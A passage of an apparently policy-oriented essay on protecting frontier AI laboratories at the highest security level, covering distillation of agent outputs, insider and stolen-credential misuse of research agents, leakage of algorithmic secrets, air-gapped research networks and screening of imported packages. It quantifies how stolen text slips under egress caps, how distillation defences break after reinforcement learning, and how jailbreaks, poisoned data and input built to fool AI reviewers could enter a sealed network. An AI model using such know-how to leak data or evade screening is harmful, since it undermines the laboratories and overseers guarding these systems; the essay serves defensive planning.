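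The volume of text is also far greater. Thirty thousand agents that each write 50 tokens a second produce about 130 billion tokens a day. If the average exchange in Alibaba's campaign contained 1,000 tokens of output, which is only a guess, the campaign collected about 151 billion tokens, which the agents would produce in 28 hours. A thief who copied 1 percent of the agents' text would get 1.3 billion tokens a day and match the campaign's total in about four months, roughly as long as the campaign took.

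The published training sets are smaller still. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per example, DeepSeek's 800,000 examples come to 4 billion tokens, which a 1 percent leak would supply in three days. If only 3,700 of the agents are busy at a typical moment, the leak falls to 160 million tokens a day, and collecting the same set would take 25 days.

The logs record long research tasks done by the withheld model, which is what a rival laboratory would most want a student model to learn. Not all of the text would be useful for training, because agents write many routine commands and repeat each other's work, and a thief who only copies logs can't choose what the model is asked.

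An egress limit designed to protect the weights does little against this. For the 10-terabyte model used earlier, RAND's suggested cap allows 500 gigabytes a year. At 4 bytes per token, a thief who could use the whole allowance would need these times:

| What the thief sends out | Size | Time under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Full weights | 10 TB | 20 years |
| Weights shrunk 16-fold | 625 GB | 15 months |
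| 800,000 examples | 16 GB | 12 days |
| 1 percent of one day's agent text | 5.2 GB | 4 days |
| 1,000 examples | 20 MB | 21 minutes |

Compressing the text tenfold would cut each of the last three times to a tenth. The smallest set is only about twice the size of the chip documents that Linwei Ding took from Google unnoticed.

In their SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues count a model's outputs among the assets to protect because an enemy could use them for distillation. But the agents' outputs have to leave the weight enclave to be useful, and after that the air gap is their main protection.

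### Insiders, stolen accounts and borrowed agents

Distilling the model is easiest for an employee, who already has an account, knows which projects produce the best transcripts, and may be able to copy existing logs without sending any extra queries. Heavy use wouldn't give them away either, because usage varies so much between researchers that a heavy user could add a median user's daily volume of queries without standing out.

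An outsider with a stolen credential has the same permissions as its owner but knows less about what normal use looks like. A company can restrict where queries come from by tying each account to a particular machine. On an air-gapped network, the credential is useless unless the outsider also has a person or a compromised computer inside. The company can end this access by revoking the credential, but it can't recover the answers already taken.

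Some intruders may want to use the model on the company's chips rather than copy it, for instance to look for flaws in a rival state's software or help design a weapon. The result might be only a few kilobytes of text, so no plausible egress limit would catch it. An intruder who wanted to sabotage the laboratory's research would not need to send any data out.

Criminals already use stolen access to run public models. Anthropic describes hackers who stole a company's AI key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An intruder who diverted 1 percent of 30,000 agents would have 300 of them. In under three hours, they would work a combined 800 hours, the amount of agent time used in Anthropic's weak-to-strong supervision experiment.

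Defences against distillation don't help much here, because the volume of queries is too small to stand out. The laboratory has to notice that an agent is working on something nobody authorised, which is hard if the intruder's task resembles the laboratory's own security research.

### Secrets that fit in a kilobyte

The agents' logs and code also record how the laboratory improves its models. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) define algorithmic insights as the techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They report that between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. A rival who stole the best insights could skip years of work.

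The RAND report identifies 44 ways to steal insights and defines five security levels for protecting them, in addition to the five for weights. The experts it consulted rated the routes that rely on people as highly feasible even for amateurs. For example, an employee can accidentally give away an important idea in casual conversation or a conference talk.

In the AI 2027 supplement on security, Dean says a company fails to protect its secrets if a thief gets 1 kilobyte of the most important 10 kilobytes from the past month. Stealing the weights would take about 2 terabytes a month. Dean says the secrets need about a million times less bandwidth, but those figures give a ratio of two billion. A kilobyte would take less than a tenth of a second to send under RAND's cap, and an employee could memorise it.

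Dean assumed in April 2025 that about 1,000 employees at a leading US company had broad access to such secrets, and that 0.5 to 1 percent of them would be leaking to a foreign state. In the forecast, the number with access falls to 200 during 2027. If each of the 200 has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking, the chance that at least one does is still 87 percent, compared with 63 percent if each has a 0.5 percent chance.

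Automated research could raise or lower this risk. Fewer people need to know the secrets if agents do most of the work, and Dean expects automation to make it easier to restrict staff to their own projects. But agents write down far more than people do. Their transcripts contain failed attempts, results and the reasons for design choices, which a researcher might keep in their head. An intruder with access to both the logs and the model could ask the model to find the month's most important results and summarise them in a page.

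### What the defences cost researchers

Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI also found that student models trained on the exact reasoning did better than those trained on summaries.

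Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) show in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that some defences look effective right after distillation but fail once the thief trains the student further with reinforcement learning. They conclude that hiding the exact reasoning probably won't work if the visible output is enough to reconstruct it approximately. Collecting 10,000 answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini for such a reconstruction cost about $173, and a 7-billion-parameter student trained on reconstructed reasoning improved from 68.4 to 76.0 percent on a mathematics test.

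O'Shei objects that users need the reasoning because it often contains the first sign that an agent has gone wrong. The objection is even stronger inside a laboratory, where the withheld model is new and staff are still learning how it misbehaves. A company could let automatic monitors read everything and show people the full reasoning only on request, but researchers who study the reasoning would need to request it constantly.

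Some of the newer public defences would also hinder internal research. Anthropic now stops new accounts from editing the messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because attackers use such edits to make it reveal that reasoning. Researchers routinely edit earlier messages to see how the model's behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that its new methods cut harvested data by 90 to 99 percent. Even a 99 percent cut would have left Alibaba with 1.5 million exchanges, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples.

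Per-user quotas limit how much one account can take. If the agents' daily output were divided equally among 1,000 employees, each would get 130 million tokens a day. An insider who used the full quota for harvesting would need a month to collect a dataset the size of DeepSeek's, but one the size of s1's would take only 4 percent of a single day's quota. The heaviest users would reach the limit first, and they may be the people getting the most out of the agents. Quotas are even weaker against an attacker with many accounts. In OpenAI's July case, the users sent only about four suspicious prompts each over the two days.

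Companies can detect distillation on public services because it looks unusual there. Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar prompts targeting one narrow skill. Inside a laboratory, ordinary evaluations and synthetic-data runs produce the same pattern, and AI companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. A detector would need a list of projects approved for such runs, so researchers would have to register each large run in advance.

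Detection also requires logs, which would give a thief excellent data for training a copy of the model. A complete record of the 30,000 agents' text grows by 518 gigabytes a day. The company has to guard this record nearly as carefully as the weights, or delete it sooner than its investigators would like.

The three US agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers so that the data is less useful for training. In a laboratory, a false alarm would feed wrong answers into someone's experiment. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gentler version, which rewrites the model's reasoning either to make it less useful for training another model or to plant a watermark that such a model would pick up. Researchers would then no longer see the model's original reasoning. A watermark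 also helps only if the company can test the suspected model, and a state could keep that model secret.

None of these measures protects a one-kilobyte idea, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely mainly on compartmentalisation, giving each person and system only the part of the research they need. At the top two levels they expect isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel and communication, perhaps with government help. An ordinary company could probably reach their third level, which includes formal classification of data and an insider-threat programme.

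Compartments may work better for agents than for people, because a company can start each agent with no knowledge of other projects. But agents in separate compartments could no longer share code and experiment logs freely, so they would probably repeat even more of each other's experiments.

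## Designs for state-proof facilities and the workload they could hold

Output caps, protected chips and compartments each block only some kinds of theft, so a state that fails with one method can try another. Two designs from 2026 combine such defences in a complete facility intended to reach SL5. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues is for a laboratory whose agents do research all day, and it sets no limit on the number of replicas. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a facility for a finished model that only answers requests, and this design gives up much of the flexibility that research needs.

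### A network inside a network

The SL5 draft's air-gapped network includes the weight enclaves, the researchers' offices and the clusters for experiments, and may cover several sites. Training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research take place in the enclaves because this work requires reading the weights.

Each step of an agent's work would cross the enclave's boundary twice. The agent's task and history go in to a replica of the model. The replica writes the next piece of code and sends it out, subject to the cap on outbound data. A confined machine with few privileges runs the code outside the enclave, and the result goes back in with the next request.

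Because only signed code may run in an enclave, the draft forbids interactive coding there. An interpretability researcher would have to submit each script for testing instead of typing a command and looking at the result. Outside the enclaves, the agents may run code that hasn't passed full human review. Without that exception, the whole research programme could move no faster than people can read code.

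Under these rules, a laboratory could put all 150 replicas of the illustrative fleet in one enclave, with one boundary and one set of guards. If the building didn't have enough power, the laboratory could open enclaves elsewhere, but the draft bans direct network links between enclaves, so couriers would have to carry the weights. With 50 racks in each of three buildings and a new version of the model every week, couriers would make 104 deliveries a year from the building where the model is trained to the other two.

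The same boundary protects checkpoints. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) describes a checkpoint as both a way to recover a failed training run and a portable copy of the model, and finds that common security standards don't protect checkpoints well enough. In the SL5 draft, training happens inside an enclave, so a checkpoint is as hard to remove as the weights of a running replica.

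### Windowless rooms and pairs of staff

The draft requires every machine on the air-gapped network, and every desk where someone can use the network, to be in a "Red Zone". The construction rules come from those for rooms where US intelligence agencies handle secret material. Red Zones have no windows unless safety codes require them, and no wireless devices, cameras or microphones. The walls block sound and radio signals, and people enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Racks that process the protected model need additional shielding that weakens their radio emissions by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power.

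Only people with the highest of five levels of vetting may enter a Red Zone alone, and two of them must be present at all times. Keeping two people in one building around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, or nine employees before holidays and sick leave, which is inexpensive for a data centre.

The rule is much harder to apply to offices. A researcher without top-level vetting would need a continuous escort. If one escort could watch ten researchers, a laboratory with 1,000 such researchers would need 100 escorts on duty. The alternative is to vet all 1,000 to a level the draft created for custodians of the weights. A researcher in an office still couldn't reach into the enclave, but the laboratory would have to trust far more people than the enclave itself requires.

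The Red Zone rule also makes experiments the largest part of the building programme. The compute supplement to *AI 2027* allocates 6 percent of a leading company's compute to AI researchers, 35 percent to experiments and 22 percent to synthetic data. If the fleet's 20 megawatts were the 6 percent, and power use were proportional to compute, experiments would draw about 117 megawatts, synthetic data about 73, and the whole company about 333. The chips that run experiments never load the strongest model's weights, but they still need shielded rooms and vetted staff. Halving the number of copies would save only 10 of the 137 megawatts that the fleet and the experiments need together, so running fewer copies would hardly shrink the facility.

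### RAND's inference-only data centre

RAND's design divides a facility into strictly separated parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fibre and only a sensor at the other, so no signal can return. The weights can't leak through a diode on the incoming side, even if an attacker fully controls the machines behind it. The model's answers still have to leave by another route, and a thief would concentrate on that route.

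Engineers would formally verify the protocols that connect the parts by proving mathematically that each does only what its specification allows. Such a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong or the hardware doesn't work as intended. RAND therefore also wants components with as few functions as possible, designed for this purpose from the overall concept down to the circuits.

Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, explain how a team can arrive at a design of this kind. Comer works at RAND, and the slides seem to describe the same project. The team started with the losses it wanted to prevent instead of a list of known attacks. It wrote down the steps that a generic data centre performs, removed every step and feature it could do without, defined what each remaining controller was allowed to do, and then repeated the process. Five decisions came out of this.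 The last column below is an inference from how research agents work:

| Topic | Decision | Likely effect on research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent service that tolerates delay | Agents wait at every step |
| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Tools and experiments stay elsewhere |
| Design | Custom, for a special purpose | The site can't switch to training when demand is low |
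| Material | Restricted physical inputs | Repairs and upgrades take longer |
| People | Minimal presence on site | Broken chips may stay out of use for a while |

These restrictions explain why RAND recommends such facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, but not for general use. An intelligence agency that queries one fixed model can probably accept slow answers and old software in return for strong protection, but a company with millions of customers who expect fast answers can't. RAND says that proven technology is enough to build such a facility today. It recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next steps, so there is no working facility yet in which to measure speed or cost.

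The two designs also reflect a disagreement about method. The SL5 draft adds requirements to NIST SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls for US government systems. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends this approach because the catalogue is well tested, although it was not written for AI clusters. Comer and Young think that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside". They may well be right about the strongest attackers, since every remaining feature is something to attack. But research agents need a general-purpose system, because nobody knows in advance which programs they will need to run.

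### Could a research fleet live there?

Delay would be the most immediate problem. If an agent needs 500 steps for a task and each takes ten seconds, the task takes 83 minutes. If every step also has to wait ten minutes for data to pass in and out of the facility, the task takes three and a half days.

The laboratory could keep its chips busy by running more agents and letting most of them wait. To have 30,000 busy at any moment, it would need 61 times as many, or about 1.8 million. At 25 gigabytes each, their working records would fill 46 petabytes, about 15 times the fast memory of all 150 racks. The laboratory would also have to find useful work for 1.8 million agents. Tasks that take hours but need only one request and one answer, such as working on a proof or reviewing a research plan, would suit the facility much better because a ten-minute delay would hardly matter.

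A model that changes every week could probably run there if only its weights change. A courier can bring the new weights on an encrypted drive, and the existing software can load them. Fifty-two drives a year seem compatible with restricted physical inputs, though staff would have to check each one for tampering. If researchers change the model's architecture, the inference software usually has to change too, and any verified part that this affects needs a new proof. A laboratory might manage that once or twice a year, but it could not keep up if its agents rewrote the inference software every few days. Fine-tuning and interpretability research could not be done in a building designed only for inference.

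A laboratory could still use such a facility to hold a model in an emergency. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo suggests that small pilot facilities could take in models whose importance becomes clear only after training. The laboratory would stop most of its research with that model but could keep running it for a few important tasks without leaving it on an exposed network.

### Government machines of the right size

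Nevo writes that no existing facility allows full use of a frontier model while defending it against a state's top-priority operation. He wants US agencies to study which government and commercial sites they could convert for this purpose. Defending a site is harder than finding a government computer big enough to run the copies.

El Capitan, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, has 44,544 AMD chips and draws about 30 megawatts. It has about 5.7 petabytes of fast memory, compared with 3.1 for the 150 racks. Guo and Tomlinson note that supercomputers strongly influenced the architecture of AI data centres, so the two kinds of machine have much in common. On paper, El Capitan could hold the whole fleet if engineers adapted the model to its chips. But its main job is nuclear weapons research, and the experiments would need nearly four more machines of its size.

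Newer plans are larger. In October 2025, the Department of Energy announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 NVIDIA Blackwell chips, for Argonne National Laboratory. It would have about nine times as many chips as the fleet, but Argonne's computers mostly serve open science. In November 2025, Amazon announced nearly 1.3 gigawatts of new computing capacity for the US government, spread over its top-secret, secret and less restricted cloud regions. This would be 65 times the fleet's power and almost four times the 333 megawatts for the whole company. But many agencies will want to share this capacity, and top-secret work will get only part of it.

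The Department of Energy has also chosen four of its own sites for private AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. Federal land can provide fences, guards and distance from neighbours, but a developer still has to plan for shielded racks and tamper-resistant chips before construction. Government sites could hold the replicas fairly easily. Moving the experiments as well would take a large share of the government's planned capacity or a new site.

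### Build times, clearances and money

The leading companies would start well below SL5. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports Anthropic's objection that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, but Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 largely supports the conclusion. In it, Anthropic says that its safeguards do not cover sophisticated insiders or states that use new chains of software flaws, and that no frontier developer does better.

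The SL5 Task Force wants laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. They can do that only if the buildings, chips and vetted staff are already in place, so the draft concentrates on requirements that take years to meet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, without a special effort, AI research will reach the thresholds for automation before anyone reaches SL5. The Task Force is now building mock SL5 data centres with frontier laboratories, according to a researcher's profile at MATS, a research training programme.

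Dean assumes that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to get from SL3 to SL5, while Nevo plans a national programme of two to three years. The El Capitan supercomputer took about five years from contract to operation, though its builders were also waiting for new chips. If work began in January 2027, an SL5 facility would be ready in early 2028 at Dean's pace, about when OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, and in 2029 or 2030 at Nevo's. Dean's figure is a poor basis for a construction schedule because it comes from a scenario in which AI is already better than people at cybersecurity.

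Vetting staff may take as long as building the facility. A company can ask employees to fill in a form modelled on the government's and can interview their references, but it may use only sources legally open to it. Thiergart and colleagues doubt this is enough against a state. They also say privacy laws in California and Illinois may limit how closely a company can monitor its staff. The government can search intelligence records, but a top-secret clearance often takes many months. Nevo wants faster clearances for key people in the industry.

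Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to help willing AI companies secure their most advanced models, including by vetting staff. Officials had earlier suggested barring foreign employees of US laboratories from frontier models, but dropped the idea after the industry objected. A government-run facility could have much the same effect as that ban, because US clearances normally require citizenship. Losing those researchers might slow a laboratory more than any air gap would, though the loss would matter less as agents took over more of the research.

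Nevo puts the cost of full-scale SL5 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and companies would help run them, much as contractors run the national laboratories today. AI companies could pay that much themselves, since Anthropic alone had signed $321.4 billion of future leases by mid-2026. Nevo's case for public money is that companies underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm, an argument IAPS also makes, and that a company that spends heavily on security can fall behind rivals that don't.

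Regulation could change those incentives without public ownership. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, says laboratories should be required to do much more. Another RAND report, which examined seven US security regimes in fields such as nuclear power and health care, warns that overly strict rules could slow innovation and keep small firms out. Government ownership would also have a political drawback, since a company that moved its strongest model into a government building would give the government physical control over it.

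There is more agreement on starting small. Nevo wants pilot facilities that support inference but not large-scale training, and IAPS's *After Mythos* recommends a small secure inference pilot to find out what advanced security costs. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that several agencies may have to work together for companies to reach the highest levels of security. A pilot would measure delay, repair times and staffing for inference, but would provide little information about the experiments, which would take up most of a research site.

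### Would such a facility stop a state?

The security forecast that accompanies *AI 2027* draws on anonymous polls of security professionals at AI security workshops. There was strong agreement that a state would steal a frontier US model before 2030, which Dean takes as a sign that current defences are far from adequate. Respondents also broadly agreed that AI companies would probably need government help to reach SL5. There was somewhat less agreement that reaching it would take top-priority help and more than six months. The answers also suggested that a spy or a coerced employee could plausibly remain even among 200 closely watched staff.

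These polls are weak evidence, because the samples were small and people who attend such workshops probably worry about state hackers more than their colleagues do. Some may also work for organisations that would benefit from government programmes. The forecast dates from April 2025, before the break-ins of 2026 and the release of either facility design. The result on government help is still believable. Thiergart and colleagues, who worked with security staff from the laboratories, also identify things that companies can't easily get by themselves, such as government-grade encryption devices and chips from factories the Pentagon trusts.

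A more radical view is that SL5 is impossible for weights in use. On this view, no set of measures could give such weights an 80 percent chance of staying secure through two years of a great power's best efforts to steal them, and the only sure protection is not to create the model. Intelligence services have techniques that are missing from published lists of attacks, and the defender has to anticipate every technique.

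Those who think SL5 is achievable reply that it assumes an attacker running a billion-dollar operation, not a state that considers the effort as important as its own survival. A sceptic can accept this and still think that two years is too long.

Part of the dispute is about how long the protection has to last. Dean's two-month test requires a 95 percent chance of preventing a theft. If a state made a new, independent attempt every two months, each with a 5 percent chance of success, the weights would have only a 54 percent chance of remaining secure for two years. Raising that to 80 percent would require each attempt to have less than a 2 percent chance of success. But a laboratory that replaced its best model every four months would need to protect each version from only two attempts, and would have a 90 percent chance of doing so. Replacing the model helps only if the attacker has to start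 again with each new version, and a spy on the staff or a backdoor in the chips would remain in place from one version to the next.

Sceptics also doubt that companies would accept the isolation and supply-chain controls that SL5 requires. They expect companies to adopt something weaker and call it SL5. The SL5 draft makes this too easy by letting a company's own security chief certify the building, and Thiergart and colleagues themselves ask how much such a certificate is worth. Nevo proposes a much harder test, in which the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter, using unpublished software flaws, physical intrusion and insiders' credentials.

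## Automated research without an internet connection

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues puts the whole research network behind an air gap, so the agents can't download a package, read a new paper or search the web. How much this slows them depends on how often they need something from outside and how long it takes to bring it in. Guo and Tomlinson write that in ordinary AI data centres, storage systems often fetch outside data for training, and a model may consult outside databases before it answers.

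### What the agents would miss

A rough sorting of what a research agent uses in a working day looks like this:

| What the agent uses | How it gets inside | What isolation takes away |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment chips, code, logs of earlier trials | Already there | Nothing |
| Older papers, standard datasets, simulated tasks | One copy | Very little |
| Software packages, manuals, security fixes | Regular updates | The newest versions, for a while |
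| New papers and web pages | A stored snapshot, refreshed regularly | Pages that nobody copied |
| Other developers' open models | A copy after each release | Very little |
| Rivals' closed models | No way in | Direct comparisons |
| Live websites and users | Recorded data only | Live tests |

Some research rarely needs more than the first row of the table. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes agents that propose a change to a training recipe, test it, record the score and try again. In one run, 57.9 percent of the shell commands that an audit could interpret involved the agents' shared records.

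### Tests with and without the web

In *OWE-Bench*, Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) gave five models 26 long engineering tasks, including six in machine learning, such as teaching a small language model chess tactics. Each model tried every task eight times with web search and eight times without. Runs with search access scored 0.003 higher on average (95 percent confidence interval −0.011 to 0.018), on a scale where 1 is roughly the best attainable result. Only 13 percent of the runs with access used it, so the team also told two models, on five tasks, to research earlier work before writing any code. Of these 80 runs, 79 searched the web, and the average score was the same as for runs without access.

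The search tool used a stored copy of the web from October 1, 2026, which an isolated laboratory could also have. When search did help, it often supplied a detail the agent needed for an existing plan. One agent looked up the exact instruction syntax for a new NVIDIA chip and had a faster program nine minutes later. Of 180 ideas from the web that ended up in a final product, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline runs. The models had presumably learned most of the relevant methods in training. That knowledge goes out of date, so a laboratory that kept the same model for a year would need the stored copy more.

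Neither group could download packages, data or models, and the task designers had already supplied the tools. The experiment therefore measures the value of search in a laboratory that already has the tools agents need. If a tool were missing, agents might spend days rebuilding it.

*DoGBench* (2026), a test of agents that write software documentation, gives a rough idea of how often offline agents need something from outside. Its reviewers examined 683 offline runs on tasks that every agent had failed. In 73 of them, the agent tried to use the network, mostly to install software or check its work. In only 10 runs, or 1.5 percent, did the agent look for outside facts that a correct answer required. If 30,000 agents each finished one task a day and 1.5 percent of the tasks needed outside material, the laboratory would receive 450 requests a day. Reviewing each for half an hour would keep 28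 people busy, though many requests would be duplicates. Other agents may need even less. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), a study of agents that write solvers for logic problems, the agents could install packages but not use the web, and none tried to install any.

Web access made more difference in a test of mathematical proofs. In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent system to prove 51 results from published papers. It completed 18 proofs without the web, 20 when it could search abstracts from before a cutoff date, and 29 with the live web. But the live web may contain the published proofs, and agents do find such answers. In an early web-enabled trial of *DoGBench*, agents retrieved the real project's solution in 26 of 85 runs. The jump from 20 to 29 therefore probably overstates how much live access would add to new research, where nobody has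 published the answer. Some of the jump may also come from reading whole papers instead of abstracts, and a laboratory could provide those papers offline.

### A package and a dataset cross the gap

Suppose that an agent needs a new version of a numerical library. A typical import might go like this:

1. The agent checks the internal mirror, a local copy of public software collections, finds only the old version and files a request.
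2. A machine outside the gap downloads the new version and every package it depends on, checks the publishers' signatures, and puts the files in a staging area separate from the internal network.
3. Scanners look for malware and for text or code designed to manipulate AI models.
4. People review anything the scanners flag and approve or reject it.
5. The approved files go in through a data diode.
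6. Staff test the library on a separate machine and add it to the mirror, where every agent can install it.

If the library has to run beside the weights, it must also pass the weight enclave's own testing and signing.

Governments already work in a similar way. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2021), a guide from Australia's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, lists diodes and content filters among the common tools for moving data between networks of different sensitivity, including bulk imports into classified ones. For systems up to top secret, the agency's June 2026 rules require staff who import data by hand to scan it for malicious content and quarantine whatever fails until someone has reviewed it (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). Logiq, a British consultancy, also recommends testing imports in a separate environment and warns that a file may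 depend on software the protected network doesn't allow.

A new dataset takes the same route, but its size can make review slow. Ten terabytes of text would cross a diode running at 10 gigabits per second in just over two hours. At 10 kilobytes per document, that is a billion documents. If the scanners flagged one in 10,000, ten reviewers spending a minute on each of the 100,000 flagged documents would need about four weeks. The draft allows them to review only a sample of the flagged items, if the sample is large enough to check how well the scanners work. The laboratory could then discard the flagged documents that nobody reviewed, because losing at most one document in 10,000 hardly affects a dataset. It can't discard flagged files from a package in the same way, because the package may not work if a single file is missing.

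Thiergart and colleagues set no time limit for any of these steps, and classified sites seldom publish how long their imports take. Ordinary updates can wait for a weekly batch, but a serious security flaw needs a faster fix, even on an air-gapped network, because an attacker may already have someone inside.

### Hostile material in a sealed network

An attacker who can't get anything out of the network can still do damage inside it. A malicious package could corrupt experiments, or make training runs fail often enough to delay the laboratory's work by weeks. It could also collect secrets and hide them in a later approved export. Because all the agents install from the same mirror, one bad package could reach thousands of them.

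Ordinary software updates are a realistic way in for an attacker, as OpenAI's download of a compromised package in April 2026 showed. In 2024, an engineer found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool used in many Linux systems, about five weeks after the compromised version was released. The person who planted it had spent more than two years becoming a trusted contributor to the project, so checking the publisher's signature would not have helped. Waiting six weeks before installing new versions would have kept this backdoor out, but waiting four weeks would not. Either rule would need exceptions for urgent security fixes, and an attacker could try to exploit those exceptions.

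Material aimed at the models is harder to catch. Thiergart and colleagues treat poisoned training data and jailbreaks (text that gets a model to ignore its restrictions) as malicious code. They want the laboratory to screen all text, code, images, audio and video, regardless of their intended use. But they say reliable detection "remains an open research problem" and the best available defences are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, whom SL5 is meant to stop.

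Human review does little to catch attacks that the detection software misses. The draft's overview suggests that all outside data goes through both automated detection and human review, but its detailed rules require human review only for data that the software flags or can't process. People couldn't read all of a large dataset, and a laboratory with thousands of agents will be tempted to let AI do the reading. The draft warns that malicious code may contain input designed to fool an AI reviewer. It also tells laboratories to record which version of the detector screened each item, so that they can rescan old imports when detection improves.

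The staging area is also a target, because an attacker who controls the screening machines could approve a malicious package. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that government laboratories often keep their data preparation areas and AI training systems in less restricted spaces than their classified networks. A laboratory therefore has to guard the screening machines nearly as well as the network behind them, even though the machines must receive files from the internet.

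### A frontier model on a classified network

At least one government laboratory already runs a leading company's model offline. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on August 28 that OpenAI's o3 was running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network. Venado has 2,560 NVIDIA Grace Hopper chips, about a quarter as many as the illustrative fleet of 150 racks. Scientists from the three US nuclear weapons laboratories share the machine, and their planned work includes research on how plutonium ages. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that scientists at Los Alamos increasingly rely on AI for their most ambitious research.

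Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) had reported the deal on January 30, so it took about seven months to get a model running. Much of that time may have gone into moving the supercomputer to the classified network, so the delay is a poor measure of how long it takes to import a model. Still, when the scientists began, their model was no longer OpenAI's newest, because GPT-5 had come out earlier in August.

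Working offline is easier for Los Alamos than it would be for an AI laboratory. Its scientists use a finished model, whereas an AI developer would have to keep changing its model, training code and data. Much of the data the Los Alamos scientists need was also probably on classified systems already. They isolate the network mainly to protect their own secrets. *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), recommends air-gapped AI for defence and research laboratories for similar reasons, such as keeping sensitive queries away from cloud providers.

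### Which research suffers

Reinforcement learning in simulated tasks should work well without an internet connection. The tasks, the program that scores them and the chips can all be inside the laboratory, and the agents can write new tasks themselves. Improving training recipes, making chips run faster and studying the model's internal workings should also work well offline. A laboratory that is ahead of its rivals also has less to learn from their papers. Isolation makes some tests more trustworthy, since the model can't look up the answers online.

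Learning from users is much harder. A withheld model has no public users, so the laboratory would have to import conversations from its released models. Anyone with an account can write part of what gets imported, so these conversations are one of the easiest ways to get hostile material inside. Old conversations can show what people ask for and where a model failed them, but not how people would respond to a new model.

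Research on web-browsing agents would suffer most. *AgentHeal* (2026) studies what agents do when a website blocks them, for example with a paywall or a CAPTCHA. A well-behaved agent respects the barrier and looks for the information elsewhere. A laboratory can build imitation websites with the same barriers, but it can't copy every site that might hold the information, and real sites keep changing. Training one model across several locations would also suffer without fast links between them.

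### Around the weights or around everything

A company could avoid most of these drawbacks by isolating only the weights. The model would run in an enclave, while the machines that carry out its commands stayed online. Agents could then install packages and search the web almost as they do now.

But every search also sends text out. If 30,000 agents each sent one 100-byte query a minute, they would send 4.3 gigabytes a day, about three times what RAND's suggested cap would allow for a 10-terabyte model. A thief could hide stolen material among the queries, and a one-kilobyte research secret would fit into ten of them. The agents' code and logs would also be on machines that attackers can reach over the internet, so isolating the weights alone would do little to protect the laboratory's ideas or to prevent distillation.

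An air gap around the whole research network protects the ideas as well. The agents can still search a web snapshot stored inside it without sending queries to anyone outside. In the engineering tests by Cole and colleagues, working without even a snapshot made no measurable difference, so the wider gap may hinder the work much less than researchers fear, provided the laboratory stocks the network well and doesn't depend on live users or websites.

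Before building an air gap, a company could test how it would affect its own research by cutting some of its agents off from the internet for a month, giving them a mirror and a snapshot, and recording every request that fails. It could use that record to decide what to copy in, how many reviewers to hire and which projects to keep outside the air gap.

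## Giving most of the research work to weaker models

A laboratory could also run fewer copies of its strongest model by giving it less of the work. Thiergart and colleagues suggest letting only plans leave the weight enclave. A laboratory could extend this by keeping the strongest model on a few guarded replicas, where it would choose experiments and judge results, while weaker models elsewhere would write the code, run it and report back.

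Giving most of the work to weaker models would, in theory, greatly reduce how much the laboratory has to run its strongest one. If the strongest model writes 5 percent of the tokens, only 1,500 of the 30,000 busy agents use it, and each of them directs 19 agents that run on weaker models. The illustrative 150 replicas fall to 7.5, or 8 in practice, and the strongest model's text falls from 518 gigabytes a day to 26.

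The 5 percent has to cover everything the model writes, including reasoning that never leaves the enclave. Models read faster than they write, but reading everything the weaker agents wrote would still take another 15 to 48 replicas. About eight replicas are enough only if the strongest model works from short reports, which the weaker models would write about their own work.

### How few bits have to leave the enclave

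*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, April 2026) studied how little data a strong model can send and still help a weaker one. It used Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, in which Haiku is the small model, Sonnet the medium one and Opus the large one. Rinberg also co-wrote the earlier proposal for detecting weights hidden in a model's answers.

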